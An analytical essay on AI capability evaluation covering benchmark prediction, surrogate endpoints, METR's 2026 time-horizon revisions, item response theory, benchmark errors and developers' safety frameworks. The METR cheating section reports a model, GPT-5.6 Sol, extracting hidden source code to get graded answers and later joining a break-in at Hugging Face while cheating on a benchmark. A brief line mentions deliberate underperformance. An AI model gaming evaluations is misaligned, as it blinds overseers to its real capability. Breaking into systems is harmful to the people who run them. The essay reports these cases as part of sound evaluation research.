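A developer most wants a prediction when a new model is better than any that experts have assessed. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies this case on an easier problem, estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark from at most 50 of its items. It compares 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models per benchmark. When old and new models came from the same mixture, a regression on randomly chosen items had 37% less error, on average, than simply averaging the scores on those items. When the methods had seen only weaker models and had to predict the scores of the strongest, most no longer beat the simple average.

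The exception, like the correction for autograders, adjusted its predictions using a random sample of the new model's own results. But its advantage was modest and shrank as the new models outperformed earlier ones by more. A developer with no expert assessment of the new model can't use such a method, because the correction requires some of those results.

A more sophisticated regression helps only when there are enough calibration models. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) chose items that predict the total score without duplicating one another. This method outperformed the alternatives with 30 or 50 calibration models but did poorly with very few. Nobody has laboratory assessments of anywhere near 30 models.

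Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) report more encouraging results in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and predicted the missing ones. For 27 models, they predicted each model's scores using only data from models released earlier and a few of the model's own scores. The typical error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. But they counted the known scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 30 scores and ten are known, the median error over all 30 is about the lower quartile of the errors on the 20 real predictions. Part of the improvement from five known scores to ten therefore comes from this way of counting.

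Zeng and Papailiopoulos's work on when to trust a prediction seems more useful. Predictions were better when the data included a model with a very similar pattern of scores and when the calibration models were recent. They combined such signs with the amount of disagreement between prediction methods to identify the most reliable predictions. Among the 20% rated most reliable, the typical error was 1.83 points, down from 4.6. A developer could therefore send a model to experts first if it resembles none of the models they have already assessed.

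### Whether a specialised score adds anything to general ability

A biology score could predict very well how much a model helps with laboratory work, even if it measured nothing specific to biology. Newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so nearly any two tests will correlate across models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two numbers per model accounted for over 90% of the variation in scores on benchmarks run on the same models. They also cite a study by Ilić and Gignac in which a single factor explained 85% of the variance across 591 models.

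They also hid all the benchmarks on the same topic as the one they were predicting, such as the other mathematics tests when predicting a mathematics score, and the prediction error didn't change detectably. So a correlation between a specialised test and an expert assessment isn't enough to show that the test's specialised content explains the correlation. Topic could still matter, and hazardous biology might be more distinct than the mathematics, coding, agent and knowledge tests that supplied most of the scores.

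Of the 100 items PACE selected to predict SWE-bench Verified, a text-only coding benchmark, 65 involve interpreting images. For SWE-bench Multimodal, which includes images, it selected only 25 such items. Song and colleagues explain that the visual items separate leading models most clearly, while most of the models do well on the direct coding items. This makes the visual items useful for prediction, but it also means they probably track overall strength more than coding skill.

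This makes little difference while every model improves at everything together, but it matters when one capability changes independently of the others. For example, a developer might remove virology papers from the training data, or someone might train a small model heavily on them. A proxy that actually measures general ability would miss both changes, and the second is one that a safety test especially should catch.

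To find out whether a specialised score adds information, a developer could:

1. estimate each model's general ability from tests in unrelated fields
2. predict the expert assessments from general ability alone, leaving out one model at a time
3. add the specialised score and repeat
4. check whether the error on the left-out models falls.

A quicker check is the *partial correlation*, which is the correlation that remains after accounting for general ability. If the biology score and the laboratory result correlate at r, and each correlates with general ability at g, it is

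partial correlation = (r − g²) / (1 − g²)

Suppose the biology score and the laboratory result each have a correlation of 0.9 with a general capability score. Controlling for the general score reduces a correlation of 0.85 between the biology score and the laboratory result to 0.21, and a correlation of 0.95 to 0.74. By the usual formula, detecting a partial correlation of 0.74 with 80% power takes about 13 models, but detecting one of 0.21 takes about 175. With five or six assessed models, a developer can't tell a useful biology test from a general one unless the biology test is extremely good.

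Choosing models more carefully would help more than adding a few extra ones. Experts could assess pairs of models with similar general ability but very different biology scores, including versions of one model with and without training on biology. Ordinary releases also differ in their relative strengths. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Google's models scored 5.5 points higher on science questions than their coding scores predicted, and Anthropic's scored 6.9 points lower. Because models from the same company tend to share such patterns, three of them provide less information than three from different companies.

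### What medicine learned from surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have worked on the same problem for decades. Waiting to see whether patients survive is slow and expensive, so trials often use a *surrogate endpoint*, such as tumour size, that responds sooner. In 1989, Ross Prentice set out conditions for trusting one. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* applies them to a drug for multiple sclerosis, with relapses in the first year as the surrogate for lasting disability after two:

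1. The treatment improves the outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the outcome correlate.
4. After adjustment for the surrogate, the treatment has no remaining effect on the outcome.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. For AI, it requires that once we know a model's cheap score, knowing which model it is tells us nothing more about its assessed capability. Cybench fails this condition because Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both have perfect scores but performed very differently on AISI's cyber range.

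*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that it is also hard to check, because a single trial usually lacks the statistical power. In practice, researchers often count a statistically nonsignificant effect as "no remaining effect", so a trial can meet the requirement because it is too small to detect the effect that remains.

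Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues therefore proposed in 2000 pooling many trials and measuring two associations. The *individual-level* association shows whether patients with better surrogate results have better outcomes. The *trial-level* association shows whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Predicting a new treatment's effect on the outcome requires the trial-level association, to which each trial contributes roughly one data point.

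A regression across finished models, like the five-model example, resembles the individual-level association. It shows that models with higher scores tend to be more capable. It doesn't show that a change that raises a model's score by ten points will raise its capability by the amount the regression predicts. To show that, the developer would need expert assessments before and after many such changes.

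The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows how much the two associations can differ. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppress those beats. CAST compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with placebos. It included only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed in a preliminary phase, so every patient had done well on the surrogate. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebos (3.5%).

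The extra beats were a warning sign, but suppressing them didn't repair the damaged heart, and the drugs could themselves cause fatal rhythms. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that Prentice's model leaves out common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, and that because of such causes a treatment can improve the surrogate while worsening the outcome. General ability is one such cause for AI models.

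### Training towards the proxy

Developers regularly try to raise their models' scores. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 argues that a benchmark ends up measuring the simplest way to improve its score, because people and models will eventually find it. This can happen without cheating. For example, if a company trains its next model on visual puzzles, the PACE prediction for SWE-bench Verified could rise even if the model is no better at fixing software.

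Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, tried to predict how much real improvement a developer gets from optimising a proxy. (Their method is also called PACE but has no connection with the other one.) They used people's repeated ratings of texts such as summaries and translations, and modelled optimisation as giving more weight to texts with high proxy scores. If d measures how far this shifts the mix of texts away from the original, the gain in human ratings is approximately

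gain = A√d + Bd

A depends on the correlation between the proxy and the ratings. B depends mainly on how good the texts with extreme proxy scores are, and if B is negative, the gain tapers off. Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of one point and the correlation is 0.6, so A is about 0.85. At d = 0.1, the predicted gain is 0.27 points if B is zero but only 0.17 if B is −1. Two proxies that correlate equally well with expert judgement can therefore produce quite different gains when someone optimises them.

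On held-out ratings, this formula predicted the gain better than the version with A alone. In a small experiment with actual training, the gain was about half what the idealised model gives for the same d. A fixed reward model scored that experiment instead of people, so it is only modest evidence about human judgement.

Choi and colleagues tested values of d only up to 0.1 and made no forecast for strong optimisation. Even generating two answers and keeping the one with the higher proxy score gives a d of about 0.19, by a standard formula. Training a model for weeks on material that resembles a test could go far beyond the range in which anyone has checked the prediction.

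Selecting models by their proxy scores is also optimisation. Song and colleagues suggest using their method to rank candidate models and monitor versions during training. Suppose a developer has ten equally good candidates and picks the one with the highest predicted score. If the prediction errors are independent and as large as the average error PACE reports, that prediction will be about seven points too high. Versions of the same model probably share much of their error, so the overestimate should be smaller. The developer should still run the full benchmark on the chosen model before quoting a score.

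Developers usually want low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer might train a model to refuse virology questions, or to forget the answers. A line fitted to ordinary models would then predict that a novice using the model is less likely to succeed in the laboratory. But if the training only affected questions worded like those in the test, a persistent novice could get as much help as before, and the prediction would understate the risk.

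After training of this kind, the old calibration no longer applies, and experts need to assess the model again. If they assess the versions from before and after the training under the same conditions, they can tell whether the score fell because capability fell. Each pair of assessments would also add a data point for estimating the trial-level association, which nobody has yet measured for any test of dangerous capabilities.

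## Keeping scores comparable when tests, graders and models change

A line fitted through earlier models' scores helps with a new model only if a score of 70 still means what it did when those models took the test. Testers replace questions, correct marking errors, switch autograders and give models better tools, and any of these changes can move a score even if the model stays the same. METR changed how it measures its time horizon several times in 2026 and published many of the before-and-after figures, which makes it an unusually well-documented case.

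### How METR's time horizon moved in 2026

To find a model's horizon, METR gives it tasks that take people from a second to more than 20 hours and fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The result therefore depends on the choice of tasks, the estimates of how long people need, the shape of the curve and the rule for marking an attempt as a success.

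#### New tasks

In January 2026, METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or the human time of 53 others, which leaves only 102 tasks that are the same in both. It mostly removed or changed tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It then estimated new horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, including these:

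| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The later GPT-4's horizon was more than one and a half times as long as the earlier GPT-4's on the old suite, but the two horizons were practically equal on the new suite. Claude Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 shrank from a factor of 2.1 to 1.5, while GPT-5's lead over the later GPT-4 grew from a factor of 16 to 59.

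Progress also looks faster, because the estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. For models since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. Extrapolated over a year, horizons would grow 4.6-fold on the old suite and 6.9-fold on the new one. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The new estimates mostly fall within the old confidence intervals, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks and the new suite keeps much of the old one.

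Suppose a developer had set an indicative threshold of 200 minutes in 2025. GPT-5 would have been well below it on the old suite and above it on the new one. The developer couldn't simply convert the threshold, because the horizons of the four newest models in the table rose by 7% to 55%. The equivalent threshold could be anywhere from 214 to 310 minutes.

Comparisons are also confusing when only some models have been rescored on a new test suite. In January, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes on the old suite and none on the new one. It looks worse than GPT-5, which had 214 minutes on the new suite, but GPT-5 had only 138 minutes on the old one.

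METR switched to different test software at the same time, which could have made the effect of the tasks impossible to isolate. But it also ran three models in all four combinations (horizons in minutes):

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
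| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks clearly account for o3's rise, since the new software lowered its horizon on the old tasks and made little difference on the new ones. GPT-4o's confidence intervals on the old tasks overlap heavily (4 to 18 minutes with the old software, 3 to 12 with the new). METR still found that GPT-4o did significantly better with the old software, which checking for overlap would have missed. METR compared the scores task by task, which removes the variation that comes from the choice of tasks.

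#### A corrected curve

The curve METR fits is

success rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log h − log t)))

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of attempts at one-hour tasks.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The software had penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the suite, so its 50% point lies near the edge of the data, and a shallower curve puts that point at a longer task length. This overstated strong models' horizons, while weak models' horizons were understated. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, so it narrowed the gap between old and new models. The doubling times from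 January predate the correction and are probably a little too short.

This revision was easy to apply because it needed only the stored record of passes and failures, so nobody had to rerun the test on any model.

The correction also prompted a check of other choices in the analysis. Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest model at the time, and its horizon turned out to be very sensitive to them:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
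|---|---|
| Corrected curve | 12 hours |
| Same, but with every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The 9-hour figure is odd because it is a lower score for a model that did strictly better on the test. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and those failures flatten the curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without them, the curve is steeper and the horizon is shorter.

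The human times for long tasks are unreliable. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have times from people who did them, and METR thinks 80% of its estimated times are within a factor of four of the true time. The longest estimates are likely to be too long, since the highest values in noisy data are usually overestimates. Adjusting for this hardly changes the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so it would mainly lower the most recent points on the trend. The adjustment is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out an effect of zero.

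The newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, which covers every figure in the table. In a January note for METR, one of the original time horizon paper's main authors complained that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. The width of the Opus 4.6 interval supports his complaint, particularly for the strongest models.

#### Cheating

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and couldn't settle on a horizon at all. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on how to count such attempts:

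| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that Sol is about level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the usual marking rule. If cheating counts as success, Sol's horizon is at least 24 times as long. Horizons double every four months, so the choice of rule makes a difference equivalent to about a year and a half of progress.

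What the score measures depends on how Sol's cheating attempts are counted. Counting them as failures assumes that Sol couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which may be wrong for a model that cheats by habit. Excluding them assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, and it left no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as successes measures what Sol can get past the grader. This is little evidence of research ability, but it has some relevance to cyber risk, because Sol later took part in the break-in at Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark.

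METR calls none of the three figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This seems reasonable, but it means the time horizon contributed almost nothing to the conclusion. A better measurement would need tasks without the loopholes, and METR would also have to run earlier models on the repaired tasks.

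Scores can also drift when the method for detecting suspicious runs changes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. If the flagging improves, newer models will lose more runs than older models did for the same behaviour. Applying the new method to the stored records of old runs would show how much this matters.

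#### Running out of hard tasks

By February 2026, METR was describing the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November.

The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Tasks like this are closer to real research, but their scores are harder to keep stable because people, rather than a program, judge success. If different researchers judge the work next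 year, or the same ones have become harder to impress, a model could get a different score for the same work.

### Joining two versions of a test

Educational testers have the same problem when they write a new exam every year. Their main tool is *item response theory*, which estimates the difficulty of each question (or *item*) together with the ability of each person who takes the test. The usual formula for the probability of a correct answer is

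P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the person or model, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is how sharply the item separates strong from weak. If θ equals b, the probability is 50%. With a = 1, it is 73% for a model one unit above the item's difficulty and 88% for a model two units above.

The probability depends only on the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (b). Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If testers analyse an old and a new version separately, each analysis will have its own zero, and a model at 1.1 on one scale can't be compared with a model at 1.1 on the other.

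*Anchor items*, questions kept in both versions, solve this. They haven't changed, so any difference in their estimated difficulty must come from the different zeros. Suppose a = 1 throughout and the anchors' average difficulty is 1.2 on the old scale and 0.4 on the new one. Adding 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 to every value on the new scale converts it to the old one, so a model at 1.1 on the new scale is at 1.9 on the old.

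The conversion goes wrong if the anchors have become easier for some reason other than the models' ability. Suppose their answers have leaked into the training data of newer models, and their average difficulty on the new scale falls to 0.1. The testers would then add 1.1 instead of 0.8 and put the same model at 2.2. They would expect it to pass 73% rather than 67% of items as difficult as the average anchor on the old test. The error also affects every other model on the new scale, including any that were not trained on the leaked answers.

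Testers can catch some leaks by looking at the anchors one at a time. Here is how a single leaked question could produce that result:

| Anchor item | Difficulty on old scale | Difficulty on new scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| D | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| E (leaked) | 2.2 | −0.1 | 2.3 |
| Average | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Item E is an outlier, and using the median difference or dropping E gives the right answer of 0.8. But if all five questions had leaked and each had become 0.3 easier, the differences would all match and the test data would contain no sign of a problem.

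Old models can help guard against this. A model whose training finished before the leak can't have learned the answers, so testers can run it on both versions of the test and use it as the anchor. METR did something close to this in January when it ran old models on the new suite. This method works only while the models are available. METR had to run two of them, o1-preview and an early GPT-4, on the new tasks with the old software before OpenAI withdrew them, and some others were already unavailable.

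METR's curve is a version of the item response formula, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR bases difficulty on human time instead of estimating it from the models' results. It assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to test METR's assumption about how difficulty for AI rises with human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises about as METR assumes outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. His version also predicted held-out results better than METR's.

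Part of the rapid growth from GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's of an hour took place in a range where longer tasks were only slightly harder. In that range, a small change in measured ability corresponds to a large change in minutes. This may also help explain why GPT-4's horizon moved so much when the suite changed.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) extends the same method to models that took entirely different tests. It treats each benchmark roughly as a single item with a difficulty and a slope, and uses the model's percentage score in place of P. The benchmarks needn't share any questions, because models that took more than one benchmark link them.

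For example, suppose a = 1 and an old model scores 88% on an easy benchmark of difficulty 0. Its ability is then 2. If it scores 27% on a harder benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty must be 3. A new model that scores 73% on the harder benchmark has an ability of 4. The new model never took the easy benchmark, where its expected score of 98% would be uninformative.

This makes the index useful for following progress after individual tests saturate. It has several weaknesses as a measure of anything specific, however.

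Errors accumulate over a long chain of links. In the example, a mistake in the old model's score on the harder benchmark would also shift the new model's estimated ability. If many new models have trained on material that resembles a benchmark, their higher scores may be mistaken for greater ability. Scores also change when Epoch adds data or revises the fit. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.3, and a later Epoch table gives it 142.7. The difference is trivial, but because scores change, a quoted score needs the date of the edition it came from.

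As with any measure of general ability, training a model heavily on virology would also barely change its score on the index. The index is therefore a sensible control for general ability but a poor substitute for a biology or cyber score.

It is also easy to read too much into the units. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. People have used this rule to estimate horizons for models too strong for METR's suite, including one estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available. If Fithian is right that equal doublings aren't equally difficult, no fixed number of points can equal a doubling along the whole scale. No one can check the rule on models this strong, either.

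Naam compares such estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the models completed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour, and nine minutes at Google. The index's estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He concludes that the charts are badly misleading about real work.

Some of that gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task. Naam notes that a specialist already familiar with the work could be up to ten times faster. Even a full tenfold difference would leave a three- to fourfold gap, which could reflect messier work, stricter standards of success or the extrapolation itself. The comparison shows that converting an index score into a horizon, and the horizon into hours of office work, can produce an error of more than tenfold, but it doesn't show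 that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

### Faulty questions

A test can also change because someone finds errors in it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark where METR's maintainers often rejected code that had passed. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

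That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a correct solution always failed on those problems, a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that rejects other valid fixes. High scores are hard to interpret because the last few points may come partly from memory. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed.

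The audit selected problems that models fail, so it was likely to find tests that are too strict. Tests that are too lenient would mostly be among the problems models pass. The project that strengthened the benchmark's tests rejected about a fifth of the changes that had previously passed, which suggests that there are many lenient tests too. The two faults push scores in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out for any particular model.

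Epoch AI found even more errors in its own FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, its page on the corrected version from June 2026, reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of all problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. When that tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

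Strictly, those two scores aren't comparable, but the correction can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original 50 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the full set would have been only about 9% on the remaining problems. A correction this large could easily reverse the order of two models a few points apart.

Item response methods can help testers find faulty questions before an audit. Strong models should pass a question more often than weak ones. If they pass it less often, the answer key may be wrong, or the question may have a second valid reading that only strong models notice. Experts can check those questions first. Testers can delete a faulty question and recalculate every old score from stored results, but if they rewrite it, the old models have to answer it again.

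### Two scores on the same day

The software used to run a model can greatly change its score, even when the model and the questions stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two results for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long task.

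Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% in July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. Astra's two scores differ by 37 points, more than the 33 points between its standard score and Opus 5's. Comparing 99.9% with 30.2% would credit the model with an improvement that came partly from the software, and we can't tell from these figures how Opus 5 would do with similar help from Anthropic.

The foundation reasonably uses the 62.7% figure to compare models. The 99.9% figure is more useful for estimating what Astra can do, since people who use the model can have those features too. A safety tester needs both kinds of figure, one measured under fixed conditions to follow the trend and one measured with the best available set-up to judge the risk. Mixing them can make progress look faster or slower than it was.

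### What to rerun, regrade and record

When a test changes, the most direct check is to run several old models on the new version. These models should cover a range of ability, because METR's results show that a revision can lower weak models' scores and raise strong models' scores. If the software changes as well, evaluators should run at least a few models on both test versions under both software versions, as METR did with three.

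A change of autograder needs a different check, which is to regrade the old model's stored answers with the new autograder. Suppose the old autograder passed 60% of the old model's answers, and the new one passes 64% of those same answers and 66% of a new model's. The new model is therefore two percentage points better on the same autograder, not the six suggested by comparing 60% with 66%. If the old autograder is still available, running it on the new model's answers gives a second estimate of the improvement. If the two estimates differ, one autograder is probably biased towards one model's style, and specialists should grade a random sample of answers from both models.

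This requires the developer to have kept the complete answers, not just the scores. Subtracting the four-point difference between the autograders from all later scores would be quicker, but it would repeat the mistake of carrying a correction over to a new model.

Repeat runs help to separate a real change from luck. METR runs each task six times. For GPT-5, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, about a third succeeded every time, a third failed every time and a third varied. Suppose that a test has 30 such tasks and the tasks that vary succeed half the time:

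| Standard error (points) | One run per task | Six runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate on tasks of this kind | 9.1 | 7.8 |
| Difference between two set-ups on the same 30 tasks | 7.5 | 3.0 |

Repeating the runs barely improves the estimate of the model's general ability, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 30 tasks. Using 60 tasks once each would reduce the error to 6.5 points. But when the question is whether new software has shifted the scores, the tasks are the same in both conditions and the repeats more than halve the error. (The second row assumes that the change of software doesn't affect some tasks much more than others.)

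Elicitation is harder to hold constant, because a set-up that suits one model may handicap another. METR chooses and adjusts its agent software for each model on a small set of practice tasks, then measures the horizon on a separate, larger set. This keeps the procedure roughly the same even when the software differs, and avoids tuning the software to the scored tasks. Testers should still report the software, prompts, tools, number of attempts and token budget with every score, so that someone can repeat the test later. None of these checks would expose a model that deliberately underperforms on both versions.

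The expert comparison has to be renewed when the proxy changes. A laboratory trial paired with scores on an old biology test does not directly validate scores on a new one. Running the models from the trial on the new test would keep the trial useful, and it costs far less than another trial. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep those models available to testers. If companies retired the models used by the Active Site novices before anyone had run them on the next generation of biology tests, the largest public laboratory trial could no longer help calibrate those tests.

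## How AI developers combine automated tests with expert investigations

Several leading AI developers have two-stage policies for choosing which models experts examine. Automated tests screen the important new models, and experts then investigate some of them. The policies differ most in what triggers an expert investigation. This trigger also determines how much anyone can learn about the tests' mistakes.

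### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyber security, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. It is "Critical" if it creates a new kind of risk, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human involvement. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and requires them during development as well if the model is Critical.

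The procedure has four steps:

1. Every covered model takes the "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests with indicative thresholds.
2. Staff report the scores, and anything that affects how to read them, to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders.
3. The group decides that the model has crossed the capability threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs a "deep dive". A deep dive can include red-teaming, laboratory studies and tests by outside organisations.
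4. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI says it now releases improved models more often, so it needs tests that can keep up and periodic deep dives to validate those tests. But if no score crosses its indicative threshold, the advisory group may conclude that the model is below the capability threshold and recommend "no further action". The group can still order a deep dive on a model with low scores, but the framework does not require it to.

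Under its framework, OpenAI tries to make low scores trustworthy by testing models at their strongest settings, with the best available tools, and in a version that rarely refuses requests. It treats the result as only a lower bound on what the model can do, so deciding to stop at a negative result always involves some judgement.

OpenAI reports that at the first launch under this version, in April 2025, the advisory group decided that o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in any of the three areas. The Active Site trial, which used models from around the same time, later gave some support to the decision on biology.

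### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI has added to the framework but doesn't seem to have replaced it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. It keeps the two stages and adds that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them doesn't establish that the model has reached it. It also confirms that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because the company couldn't rule this out.

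In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical threshold, but GPT-6 Astra reached it before the update. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework. It was still using the April 2025 version's definition of Critical when it gave GPT-6.1 Terra that rating in October, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

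The biggest change in practice is when safety reviews happen. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one review before a model moves from isolated research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The reviews can catch a dangerous model earlier, but they don't by themselves show whether the automated scores agree with expert findings.

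It is less clear who now does this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI has also proposed limits that all developers would share, with progress measured by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Perplexity takes little effort to measure and is hard to saturate, so it is a reasonable trigger for a general review. Like other measures of general ability, though, it can't replace a virology test.

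### Other ways to trigger an investigation

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a "preliminary assessment" and a "comprehensive assessment". The comprehensive assessment was due when automated tests showed a large enough jump in capability (equivalent to four times as much effective computing power), or when six months' worth of improvements in elicitation had accumulated. The second trigger didn't depend on a score, so a model that did badly on the automated tests could still get a comprehensive assessment eventually.

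Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around public Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps. A report on overall risk can draw on more kinds of evidence than a fixed sequence of tests provides. How useful the report is for validating automated test scores depends on whether Anthropic also investigates models that look safe.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "early warning evaluations". Each has an alert threshold low enough to flag a model before it reaches a dangerous level of capability. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an alert threshold for cyber security. Google judged that the model had not reached the dangerous level, but responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

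Warning signs give developers early warning only if they appear before the dangerous capability does. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers have little reason to assume they will, because the same improvement in a model could produce both at once. The capability could also follow the warning sign so closely that both appear between two rounds of testing.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, relies least on scores. During development, a signatory runs lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points that it defines by time, computing power or stage of development. Before it puts a model with systemic risk on the market, it has to do a full assessment, normally with independent outside evaluators, even if the model scored low on the lighter tests.

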